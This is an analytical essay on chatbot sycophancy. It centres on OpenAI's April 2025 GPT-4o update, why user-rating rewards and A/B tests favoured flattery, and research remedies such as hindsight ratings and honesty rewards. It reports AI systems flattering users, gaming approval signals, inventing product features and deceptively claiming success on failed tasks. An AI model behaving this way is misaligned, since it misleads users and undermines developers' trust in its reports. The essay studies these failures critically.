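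*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI's teams examined the update on the Monday and concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The New York Times article draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. This matches the April post, in which the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The employees' account makes the thumbs signal a more likely cause than the May post's wording does, but no published measurements support it.

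#### Whether the thumbs signal was new

OpenAI's two posts give different impressions of how it had used ratings before. In the April post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it teaches its models to apply its principles by "incorporating user signals like thumbs-up / thumbs-down feedback", as if this were routine. The May post presents the thumbs signal as something the update introduced. Willison, commenting on the May post, was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the ratings this way for the first time, since it had been collecting them for years.

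Both posts can be right if OpenAI had earlier used ratings for something other than a reward in reinforcement learning, such as choosing examples for fine-tuning. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) thinks the new element was probably a reward model trained to predict thumbs ratings from single replies. He suspects it was too easy to exploit, because reinforcement learning with several rewards always optimizes the simplest one. "Always" is too strong, since the weight given to each reward also matters, but a cheerful tone is easier to learn than correct advice about medication.

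To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, describes researchers showing ChatGPT users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and training updates to GPT-4o on the users' choices. Removing the thumbs signal would therefore not have removed users' influence on the model.

The version OpenAI restored is further evidence that the signal was not the only cause. It dated from late March, and Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, counted it among "the last couple of" updates that had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost recent gains in mathematics, science and coding. If the thumbs reward was new in April, the March model had become sycophantic without it, much as the open models did during fine-tuning. The March 2025 version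 of GPT-4o that Hackenburg and colleagues found unusually persuasive may have been the same model or a closely related one.

Mikhail Parakhin, whom Goedecke quotes as an industry insider in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"*, offers a rival explanation. Parakhin recalled that when developers first let people read the profiles that a chatbot's memory had built of them, users took offence at remarks such as "has narcissistic tendencies". On his account, the later "extreme sycophancy" arose because developers deliberately made the chatbot more flattering after users reacted badly to its candour. One person's recollection is weak evidence about this update, but it describes another way users' feelings can change a model, even without thumbs-down ratings.

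### User judgment in training and in testing

Users influenced the April model twice. In training, the new signal rewarded replies similar to those users had liked. Before launch, OpenAI A/B tested the finished model with a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, their choices between side-by-side replies, and how they used the product. The results were good, and OpenAI says it launched the model because of them.

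This made the A/B test a poor check on the training. If users give praise a thumbs-up whether or not the advice is sound, a model trained to get thumbs-ups will praise them more and do well in any test that counts thumbs-ups. To catch the problem, OpenAI would have needed a measurement that flattery couldn't improve, such as how often the model corrected a mistaken user.

OpenAI also used the test to choose among models. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many versions of the update and narrowed them down to a handful by their scores for intelligence and safety. OpenAI then tried these on users. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. Even if the versions had differed only by accident, choosing among them this way would have favoured the one that flattered most, provided that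 users liked the flattery.

Accounts differ on how much OpenAI cared about return visits. Lambert writes that the people who train models' behaviour at the leading companies don't have keeping users "remotely on their radar", and he rejects the view, common among his acquaintances, that the flattery was intentional. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the team running ChatGPT. Both could be true, because the people who train a model and the people who decide which version to release may have different goals, and a model can do well on return visits even if its trainers never considered them.

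### The testers' doubts

Before each launch, experienced model designers also talk with the new model at length, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". They know the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, which include a rule against sycophancy. Some of them said the update felt "slightly off". OpenAI weighed their impressions against the model's good results in its other evaluations and the A/B test, and launched the update. In its May post, the company calls this the wrong decision.

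The published accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in extravagant language. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If so, some employees had identified the problem before the launch, even if it never became a formal finding.

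The testers who had doubts about the update had no score to support them. OpenAI admits that none of the tests it ran before deployment measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged the behaviour and the company was researching related problems. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Lambert estimates that such a launch review involves hundreds of measurements. He thinks that researchers, whose work is largely to raise measured scores, find it hard to let a hunch outweigh so many of them.

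The update was close to a natural experiment comparing trained judges with untrained users. Both groups judged the same model at about the same time, but the judges knew in detail how it should behave, while the users had only their own conversations to go on. The users approved of the model, but some of the judges had doubts. Within three days of the launch, OpenAI had come to agree with those judges. We would expect this result if a user's rating partly measures how a reply made the user feel, while a trained judge compares the reply with a standard.

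But the testers and the users differed in more than training. The testers were employees who knew they were looking for faults and could try many prompts and compare the model with its predecessors. The users had ordinary questions and no reason to be suspicious. A user given an hour and the same task might have noticed the flattery too. The testers also were not annotators in the usual sense, since they gave general impressions of a whole model. Crowdworkers in an annotation project might have liked the update as much as the A/B users did.

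It is also a single case, known only because the launch went wrong. GPT-4o had five major updates in its first year on ChatGPT. If testers were also uneasy about the others and users went on to like them, the testers' doubts in April would look more like habitual caution than good judgment. OpenAI has not published how often its testers' impressions proved right.

The episode also provides little evidence about persuasion. OpenAI's tests recorded whether people liked the model and came back to it, but nobody measured their opinions before and after they used it. The person who had stopped taking medication had made that decision before telling ChatGPT. The update is good evidence that a model can win users' approval by affirming them, but whether it changed more minds than its predecessor is unknown.

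### Why users liked the model in tests and complained after launch

Users persuaded OpenAI that the model was bad, even though users in the A/B test had just approved of it. This is partly because an A/B test reports an average. Suppose that 55% of the people in the test preferred the new model and 45% preferred the old one. The new model would win clearly, but the same split among 500 million weekly users would leave 225 million who preferred the old one. If one in a thousand of them complained in public, there would be 225,000 complaints. OpenAI has not published the real margin.

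The users who complained may also have been atypical. Goedecke points out that the software developers who post on X don't represent most ChatGPT users, and he finds it plausible that the average user loved the validation. OpenAI has the data that could test this. The company withdrew the model, which suggests that it didn't attribute the reaction only to a vocal minority, though it also had its reputation to consider.

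Flattery can also lose its appeal over time. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) describes asking ChatGPT for comments on outlines during the same week. It called her material "amazing" and "a game-changer", which she says felt good until she began to wonder whether it would ever tell her an idea was second-rate. Noshin and colleagues found the same loss of trust in about 1.3% of the Reddit discussions they studied. When ChatGPT would validate any position, people no longer knew which answers to believe, and some lost confidence in work it had praised.

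A hypothetical example shows what they had lost. If a chatbot praises 90% of good business plans and 20% of bad ones, a woman who thinks her plan has an even chance of being good should raise that estimate to about 82% when she hears praise. If the chatbot praises 95% of good plans and 90% of bad ones, the same praise should raise her estimate only to about 51%. She can't tell from the compliment alone that it means little; she has to see what the chatbot tells people with bad plans.

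A user in an A/B test sees only the replies to her own messages, so she can seldom tell whether the model praises everyone's ideas. After the same model launched, users could compare their replies with those in public screenshots, a comparison that a thumbs-up rating doesn't include. A user who is told her business idea is brilliant may find the reply perceptive until she reads that a café serving soggy cereal also "has potential". Users then began to check the model by giving it ideas they knew were bad.

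Goedecke thinks that experienced users objected because the flattery was clumsy enough to notice, and that they might have accepted a subtler version. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman that training a model not to be sycophantic may instead teach it not to be sycophantic "when it'll be obvious". Public complaints can correct only the flattery that people recognise. The model that OpenAI restored had also been sycophantic, but it had been the default for weeks without a comparable outcry.

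### Changes to launch review

The May post promised several changes to how OpenAI reviews a model before release:

- Problems of behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, can now block a launch, as other safety risks can.
- OpenAI will block launches on indirect measurements or testers' impressions even when A/B results look good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the deployment process, along with better tests of how well models follow the Model Spec.
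- Some updates will first go to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- The company will announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

The promise to let impressions block a launch directly addresses the decision that went wrong in April. Mowshowitz (2025), in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, would go further and give the expert testers a collective veto unless someone can persuade them to lift it. He also points out that a test for sycophancy guards against a failure that has already happened, and asks what OpenAI will do about failures nobody has thought to test for. Standard tests missed one of the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users, which encouraged only its most gullible users, so some of that worry is justified.

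None of these promises concerns the reward signal, and Mowshowitz found no commitment to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher whom he quotes, considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. Emmett Shear, who briefly led OpenAI in 2023, argues that the harm from gaming a reward depends on where the reward comes from. A model learns to manipulate people if it games users' reactions, while gaming a mathematics test leads it to produce wrong answers.

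OpenAI addressed training briefly elsewhere. In April it promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In August, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reported that the company had "changed how we use feedback" and was working on measures of lasting usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". OpenAI has not explained what changed. The same post says that OpenAI still looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful to them. HH had done well on daily returns, so a measure that covers more time may still reward flattery.

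In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told OpenAI employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the newer, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### What became of GPT-4o

OpenAI first tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, a model that validated users less and pushed back more against delusions. Many people found GPT-5 cold. In a post with 10,000 upvotes, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, a Reddit user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October, Altman said that some users really loved GPT-4o and that it was causing others "harm that they really didn't want".

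OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That could still be hundreds of thousands of people, and the figure understates how many would have liked to use it, because only paying customers had access and they had to select it from a menu for each new chat. To Vima reported that officials in internal meetings also cited the difficulty of containing the model's potential for harm. As of mid-2026, developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

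More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the retirement. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the earlier campaign to save the model. About 27% expressed a personal attachment, such as companionship, and 13% described relying on it for work. Some posts did both, and about two-thirds did neither. Some campaigners objected on principle to a company taking away a choice. The posters had joined a protest, so the proportions would be different among ordinary users.

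Their loyalty suggests that people don't always see through flattery with time. Goldman's pleasure faded within days, but these users still wanted GPT-4o after months of conversations and wide publicity about its faults. Some may have judged correctly that it helped them. One man told the Wall Street Journal that it had talked him out of suicide. Others may have come to depend on a chatbot that confirmed whatever they believed.

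Other users and their families sued OpenAI, and by February 2026 a California judge had combined 13 lawsuits over suicides, attempted suicides, mental breakdowns and at least one killing. Florida sued in June, and eight more states followed on 14 October. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They also cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company set out to manipulate users and make them dependent. The courts have yet to rule on these allegations, which concern far more than the April update. That update was live too briefly to explain harms that developed over weeks or months of use.

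## Ways to learn from users without rewarding influence over them

Researchers have published more detailed proposals than OpenAI has for learning from feedback, and these weaken different premises of the argument. A developer can ask people to judge later, when they know more than they learned from the conversation (premises 2 and 5). It can leave out ratings from opinion-laden conversations (premise 3) or ask for more specific feedback than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down (premise 1). It can also keep the ratings and add rewards that the chatbot doesn't earn through flattery, so that premise 6 no longer follows. Trying to weaken premise 4 makes less sense, because a chatbot that never changed anyone's mind couldn't correct a user's mistake.

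### Judging after the outcome

The woman who has just read a reply about her restaurant plan rates it partly by how well she now expects the restaurant to do. The reply can raise her expectations, and with them the rating, without improving her prospects. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call this the problem of foresight and propose using hindsight instead. Both approaches average the worth of the possible outcomes, but they take the probabilities from different places:

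- foresight value = the sum of (her own probability for each outcome after the conversation × its worth to her)
- hindsight value = the sum of (a simulator's probability for each outcome × its worth to her)

The simulator is a language model that predicts what will follow from her decision without access to what the chatbot told her. Suppose success is worth 1, failure −1 and keeping her savings 0. After the flattering reply, she invests, believing she has an 80% chance of success, so the foresight value is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the simulator predicts a 30% chance, the hindsight value is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. The candid reply scores 0 because she keeps her money. The flattering reply therefore scores higher than the candid one on immediate ratings but lower in hindsight.

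Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator can make mistakes without giving the chatbot a reason to mislead, because nothing the chatbot writes can change the simulator's probabilities. But the mistakes can still affect what the chatbot learns. If the simulator put the restaurant's chances at 60%, the flattering reply would score 0.2, and training would favour it.

The researchers tested the method on chatbots that gave advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, a customer needed a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and only the chatbot could see which of three products had it. A larger language model played the customer, chose a product and compared the service of different chatbots. In one version of the training, the larger model judged the service right after choosing, while in the other it first learned how the purchase had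 turned out.

True utility was −1 for a purchase without the required feature and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable purchase, it was the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when $400 would have been enough scored 0.8. When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, it learned to claim features that the products lacked, and satisfaction rose throughout training while utility fell below zero. Satisfaction and utility both rose when the ratings were made with hindsight.

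Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each shop with one of the two trained chatbots. The participants rated the service, learned whether anything they had bought met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then return the item, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
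| Rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received almost the same ratings at the end of the conversation, although one led to nearly three times as much regret. An A/B test that counted thumbs at that point would have shown little difference between them.

The task suits the method unusually well because a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't, and the researchers told participants which. Their definition of utility also treats a person's preferences as fixed. If a chatbot talks someone into caring less about her savings, she may judge losing them by her new values and not regret it.

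### Delayed ratings in ordinary use

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, asked real users to rate chatbot conversations again later. Eight people installed a browser extension, BITE, for two weeks. When they talked with a chatbot about a topic such as travel, homework or relationships, a pop-up prompted them to rate its accuracy, relevance, trustworthiness and other qualities. If an email similar enough to the conversation later appeared in their Gmail, the extension showed the conversation again and prompted them for new ratings.

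Participants rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. They changed their trust rating 40 times, lowering it 32 times, and their accuracy rating 23 times, lowering it 20 times. Of the five qualities the researchers tested, only trust showed a statistically significant change (p = 0.045). If the tests were independent, there would be a 23% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 even with no real change. Most of the conversations were about homework, so we can learn little from the study about quarrels or politics.

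The interviews explain the revisions better than the statistics do. One participant had confidently passed on ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy, then learned from a colleague that the policy was no longer in force. Others had tried the advice or compared it with other sources. Gebreegziabher and colleagues attribute the changes to this new information and to people recalling the original exchange, rather than to the passage of time alone. A developer might therefore get some of the same benefit without waiting, for example by showing users a competing reply before they rate the first.

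Delayed ratings are more expensive and more intrusive than thumbs. Participants received between $40 and $100 each, or roughly $5 to $11 per conversation rated twice. The extension had to read their email. It also requested access to their browsing between the two ratings, though they could refuse each request. One participant called the research "a bit personal". The trigger for the second rating is also imprecise, since a hotel's confirmation email can prompt a second rating of travel advice before the trip has started.

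A company would then have to work out which reply deserved the credit. The woman with the restaurant may have had 40 conversations about it, and her friend's cooking will have mattered more than any of them. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on training language models for users' well-being, developers rarely measure longer-term outcomes, which are hard to turn into the frequent signals that training needs.

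### False beliefs that survive their consequences

A later rating helps only if something has corrected the user in the meantime. Sharma and colleagues found a group of about 50 Claude conversations in which users had apparently come to believe in conspiracies, coordinated surveillance or the hidden feelings of someone they were attracted to. Some had ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or lost money as a result. Most still expressed belief rather than regret. If Anthropic had asked them for a second rating then, many would probably have given another thumbs-up.

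The same problem can arise in ordinary quarrels. If a chatbot convinces a man that his brother exploited him, he may stop phoning his brother. When his brother stops phoning too, the silence seems to confirm what the chatbot said. If the man waited six months to rate the conversation, he would be more confident in his rating but no better informed.

This limits the value of OpenAI's stated aim of giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Such a measure would catch the failed booking and the television without 8K, and perhaps flattery that grows tiresome, but it would miss a false belief that the user remains comfortable with. Sharma and colleagues suggest that chatbots could check in with users from time to time. This might reveal some doubts, but it wouldn't help when a user has none.

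### Choosing which ratings to learn from

A developer can also treat praise and complaints differently, using thumbs-downs to find faults and ignoring thumbs-ups when deciding what to train the model toward. In its account of the April update, OpenAI wrote that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong". A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, since users may give one for a correct answer or for a compliment.

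A thumbs-down is safer as a fault report than as a training penalty. A reviewer can read the conversation, fix errors such as an invented reference or a broken formula, and set aside complaints about unwelcome truths. Suppose instead that the model is penalised for every thumbs-down, and that candid advice gets one from 3% of users and flattering advice from 1%. The model would drift towards flattery even if nobody counted any thumbs-ups. Peng and colleagues found complaints about correct refusals in chat logs, and these had much the same effect on their reward model.

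Sorting complaints takes labour, since a million replies would bring in about 30,000 of them at BlenderBot 3's rate of about 3%. Complaints also can't reveal flattery that users enjoy, because users don't report it.

Leaving conversations that involve opinions out of the training data directly addresses premise 3. The developer would learn from ratings of code and translations but not from ratings of advice about a marriage. A classifier would have to sort the conversations, and some would be hard to place, such as the one about the letter to an estranged father.

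Habits learned in one subject can also spread to others. Liang and colleagues trained their chatbots only on shopping, then gave them general tests. On a test of sycophancy, where lower is better, the original model scored 68.5%, the one trained on immediate ratings 70.0% and the one trained on hindsight 66.7%. On tests of invented information, where higher is better, the same three models scored 0.44, 0.43 and 0.50. The harm from immediate ratings was slight, but it appeared in areas where the model had received no ratings. A warm manner rewarded in conversations about holidays could carry over to conversations about divorce.

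Excluding these conversations has another drawback. Some annotation projects already skip requests for personal or financial advice. If a company also leaves out users' ratings of these conversations, the model's behaviour on such questions will depend on its fine-tuning data and on what it learned from other subjects.

A more selective approach is to audit the ratings and keep a thumbs-up only where the chatbot was right to agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader could do this for many factual claims. All of its errors in their check were false alarms, so an audit based on it would probably discard some good examples but let few bad ones through. But Williams and colleagues found with their filters that training can still push a model towards the most indulgent replies that pass. An audit also needs a standard for when agreement is warranted, and there is no agreed standard for personal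 questions such as whether a man should forgive his brother.

### Rewards for accuracy and honesty

A developer can leave the ratings unchanged and add rewards that don't depend on users' approval. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes one such reward. OpenAI gave its reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, tasks that it couldn't complete, some of them with tools that the company had disabled, and rewarded the model for admitting that it had failed. This is relevant to the worst behaviour in Williams and colleagues' simulation, where a chatbot lied about bookings because users couldn't see the error.

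In a test with broken browsing tools, gpt-5-thinking gave deceptive answers 11% of the time, compared with 61% for the earlier model o3. When researchers removed the images from questions about charts, the rates were 9% and 87%. The models differed in other ways, and the tests resembled the training, so the reward may not account for the whole improvement. Still, the example shows how a developer can reward honesty in situations where a user would give a thumbs-up to a lie.

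OpenAI also trained the GPT-5 models to make fewer factual errors. It measured the result on prompts representative of ChatGPT traffic, using a grader with web access. GPT-5's faster model, gpt-5-main, gave 44% fewer replies with a major error than GPT-4o did. The grader and human checkers agreed on 75% of claims. Where they disagreed, OpenAI found that the grader tended to catch more errors than the humans.

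Accuracy rewards work less well against one-sided advice, because it doesn't need to contain any false claims. The flattering reply about the restaurant can praise the woman's courage, which may be real, and pass quickly over costs. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbots favoured arguments on the user's side, and a grader that checks claims one at a time could approve them all.

### Scoring sycophancy directly

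When training GPT-5, OpenAI took conversations representative of real use, scored the model's replies for sycophancy, and made that score part of the reward. It then tested the models on a fixed set of messages that might elicit flattery. GPT-4o scored 0.145, gpt-5-main 0.052 and gpt-5-thinking 0.040, where lower is better.

The company also measured sycophancy in live traffic, which it had not done in its launch tests for the April update. Unlike a count of thumbs-up ratings, this measure can't be improved by flattery. In early A/B tests, sycophancy in a random sample of replies was 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with the latest GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users.

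These figures are encouraging but hard to interpret. For live traffic, OpenAI gave only the relative fall in sycophancy, so the rate might have dropped from 8% of replies to 2%, or from 0.8% to 0.2%. The company also changed much else between the two models, and it didn't say whether the same grader supplied both the training reward and the test scores. If the same grader supplied both, part of the improvement could come from the model learning that grader's blind spots.

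User preferences also kept some influence over GPT-5. The system includes a router that chooses which model answers each message, and OpenAI continually trains it on signals including which responses users prefer and when they switch models. The router could therefore send fewer messages to a less sycophantic model and more to one that users like better, although it also learns from measured correctness.

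Before launching GPT-5.5 in 2026, OpenAI estimated how often the model would produce disallowed content, using prompts distributed like real, de-identified traffic. A sample like this would also be useful for testing sycophancy, because it would include ordinary personal questions that test writers might not think of.

Researchers disagree about what counts as sycophancy. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, reviewed five common ways of measuring it and found that none of the studies had asked people how they perceived the replies. Some tests describe a user and check whether the answer changes to suit her, which can confuse sycophancy with personalisation, such as giving a vegetarian different recipes from her neighbour. Batzner and colleagues recommend a more neutral term, such as "agreeableness bias", when nobody has measured human perceptions.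 *The Social Sycophancy Scale* has since begun to measure those perceptions.

### Models that stop listening to good reasons

Training a model to resist users can also make it ignore them when they are right. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured the two effects separately. When a model answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether it was sure, and switching to a wrong answer counted as unsupported yielding. When a model answered wrongly, it received a note with relevant evidence, and switching to the right answer counted as rational updating.

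The researchers tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each to stand firm under pressure, to accept good evidence, or to do both. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points. Ideally, yielding to pressure falls and updating on good evidence rises.

| Test | Trained to stand firm: yielding | Trained to stand firm: updating | Trained on both: yielding | Trained on both: updating |
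|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Obscure facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Fact-checking | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Mathematics | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

In fact-checking, the model trained only to stand firm became much worse at accepting evidence. Training on both goals fixed this, but in mathematics the model then gave in to pressure more often than before. Qwen3 8B, which gave in least before training, had the worst results. Training it to stand firm did not make it give in less on any test, and training it on both goals improved both behaviours on only one.

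Ma and colleagues found that many of the same internal components drive both behaviours, which would explain why it is hard to suppress one without suppressing the other. The results for obscure facts show that the trade-off isn't inevitable. Larger models may also separate the two more easily, but these experiments can't show whether they do.

Even before this training, all four models were less willing to accept evidence from a user. Their average rate of updating fell by 7 to 15 points when the same note began with "I think". In personal conversations, nearly all the evidence comes from the user. If the woman with the restaurant plan replies that the landlord has agreed to a year without rent, the chatbot should revise its advice, even though it can't check her claim. A model that dismisses her reply as pressure has become less sycophantic but also less useful. Developers who reward low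 sycophancy scores therefore also need to test whether the model still changes its answer for a good reason.

### Whose judgment should count

Every one of these remedies gives the developer more say, because the developer has to decide which complaints are justified, which agreement is warranted and what the sycophancy grader should penalise. OpenAI accepts that role, writing that user feedback is critical but that it is "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". In August 2025, for example, the company wrote that when someone asks whether to break up with her boyfriend, ChatGPT should help her think the question through rather than give an answer.

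That advice, which many people would call good, overrides a user who wants a direct opinion and would have given one a thumbs-up. She may have already heard every consideration and want an outside view. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings for potentially distorting conversations could reflect a lasting human wish to defer. They also warn that an AI that substitutes its own value judgments for the user's risks disempowering her, even with good intentions. The warning applies as much to a company's judgments about flattery as to a chatbot's opinion of someone's boyfriend.

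Hindsight ratings are less open to this objection than the other remedies, because the user is still the judge and only her information changes. Simulated hindsight is a partial exception, since the developer's model predicts what would have happened.

Another response is to let users choose how their own chatbot behaves. In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, announced styles for ChatGPT that included "friendly", "candid" and "cynical". She argued that this was far better than having the company decide on one version for everyone. The user chooses a style before reading the reply, so that reply can't influence her choice as it can influence a rating. Her taste for praise also doesn't train the chatbot that answers other people, as it could through her ratings.

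But the people most at risk from flattery may be the ones who choose it. Simo concedes that personalisation would stop being helpful if users heard only what they wanted to hear. She writes that if she could edit her husband's traits, she might be tempted to make him always agree with her, which wouldn't be a good idea. A reader commented on her post that they wanted consistency from tools and pushback from humans, and that pushback from a model could become paternalistic when they were trying to get something done.

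Companies can at least disclose how they intend their chatbots to behave. OpenAI says it published its Model Spec so that people can tell whether a reply they dislike is a bug or a deliberate decision. After the April update, OpenAI also said it was exploring "broader, democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behaviour. People consulted this way would judge a general rule without having just read a chatbot's arguments. But someone may favour candour in general and still give a thumbs-down when the chatbot is candid about her marriage. The developer then has to choose which judgment to follow.
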